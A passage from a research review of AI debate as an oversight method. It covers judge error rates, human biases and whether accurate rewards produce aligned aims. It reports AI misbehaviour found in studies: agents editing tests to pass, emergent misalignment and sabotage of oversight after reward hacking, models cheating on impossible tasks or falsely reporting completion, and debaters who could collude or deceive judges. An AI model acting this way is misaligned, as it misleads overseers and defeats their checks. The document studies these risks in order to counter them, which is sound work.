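The difficulty is deciding which questions the 1% error rate should cover. Suppose people are wrong on 10,000 of a million ordinary questions. Trained debaters might reduce every dispute to one of those 10,000, and the judges would then be wrong nearly every time. A developer could instead measure the error rate on questions that trained debaters actually raise, but the debaters have selected those questions, so there is less reason to assume that people get 99% of them right.

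A participant in the discussion of the proposal pointed out the opposite problem. If all the questions relevant to one topic make up less than 1% of the questions people face, the critic could overrule every relevant answer, and an honest proposer could not prove anything. This is safer than accepting false claims, but it would make the system useless for that topic.

Choosing the percentage is also hard when the correct answers are unknown. Developers could compare ordinary judgements with those of larger expert teams that have more time. Another suggestion was to raise the allowance until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. The safety margin would then depend on how large an allowance still permits useful progress, which may be unrelated to how often people are wrong.

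Experiments confirm that human judges have exploitable biases but have not yet established which ones to block. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, the estimated effects of individual manipulative styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 percentage points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in oversight.

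A more varied group of judges may help if its members make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for this by Voudouris and colleagues, but their own experiments with AI judges offer limited support. Wrong answers seemed to have an advantage in panels of similar models, and this reversed in diverse panels, though overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

The soundness of human input also depends on the task. The 2025 sketch restricts its agent to AI research partly because people should have fewer systematic biases there. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the sketch, is less hopeful. It argues that alignment research contains many tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how far an experiment on a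 small model applies to a more capable one. Later experiments usually expose such misjudgements in physics, but a mistaken assurance of safety in alignment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error.

Another option is to decline questions on which human judgement is untested. In the discussion of the sketch, one participant gave the analogy of Newtonian physics, whose limits began to show long before relativity replaced it. Debaters might likewise be able to show that a question is beyond what people reliably know, even if they could not convey the answer. A system that declines such questions is less useful, and a rival developer might not accept that limitation.

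### Do accurate answers show good aims?

The studies that train models with debate measure how often a model answers correctly, which is a capability. Kenton and colleagues argue that accurate rewards also matter for alignment, because mistakenly rewarding bad behaviour can teach a model more than that behaviour. In their example, a coding agent finds that it can alter the tests its program has to pass. If this earns reward often enough, the agent may learn to act as though the ends justify the means, in coding and elsewhere. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to wider misconduct emergent misalignment. A critic that exposes the cheating would stop training from reinforcing it.

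On this view, debate's main benefit for alignment is to remove one way in which training creates bad values, and it does not have to teach a model good ones. The Google DeepMind runs support part of the argument, since the proposer did not learn to impersonate the judge when it faced a critic. The runs did not test whether the models behaved differently outside mathematics.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers mixed evidence on that missing step. It compared OpenAI models that had learned to cheat for reward with models that had not. Sabotage of oversight increased in a reward-hacking version of o3-mini and decreased in the comparison model. A version of GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment, although an internal feature linked to a "toxic persona" became more active. Bad rewards can therefore have wider effects, but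 how wide depends on the model and the measure.

The objection is that a model could give correct answers while pursuing almost any aim, including winning trust in order to abuse it later. Buhl and colleagues define honesty in their sketch as giving correct answers, and they list the step from honesty to aligned action as an open problem. Accuracy on solvable problems also doesn't show how a model behaves when it can't succeed. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples.

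Debate could make a model's aims worse if, as in the main training experiments, one model plays both roles and practises deceiving the judge when it is the critic. The argument about supervision mistakes applies here too, because each false critique that convinces the judge rewards dishonesty.

A direct test would train copies of one model with a judge alone, with debate, or with an answer key. The tasks should offer real chances to cheat, such as tests that the model can edit. Researchers would then compare equally accurate versions on unrelated tasks, recording how often each one hides a failure, disables a safeguard or misleads its user. If Kenton and colleagues' argument is right, the debate-trained model would do these things less often than the model trained with a judge alone. If the two behaved alike, the gain in accuracy would not have visibly improved alignment. Training a fourth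 copy with a separate model as critic would test whether practice at false criticism does harm.

Such tests would still be indirect evidence. Nobody can safely put a very capable system in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so researchers have to combine many weaker results. Bowkis and colleagues warn that it is easy to combine them wrongly. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, all ten mislead only about once in ten million cases. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption about how models behave, the chance that they all mislead could be 20%.

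Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing debate rules do not handle such connections well enough to judge an overall safety assessment. They suggest practising on problems with known answers, such as finished research that the model has not seen. They also propose an exercise in which one team has a model hide errors in a collection of papers and a second team, with AI help, tries to find them.

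A good result in the three-way test would also leave it unclear whether the model was already misaligned when debate training began. Debate gives an accurate reward only if both players try to win, and Kenton and colleagues assume that models are not yet misaligned enough to collude at the start of training. Developers would need evidence for that assumption before training, because two colluding players could produce the same rising rewards as two honest ones.
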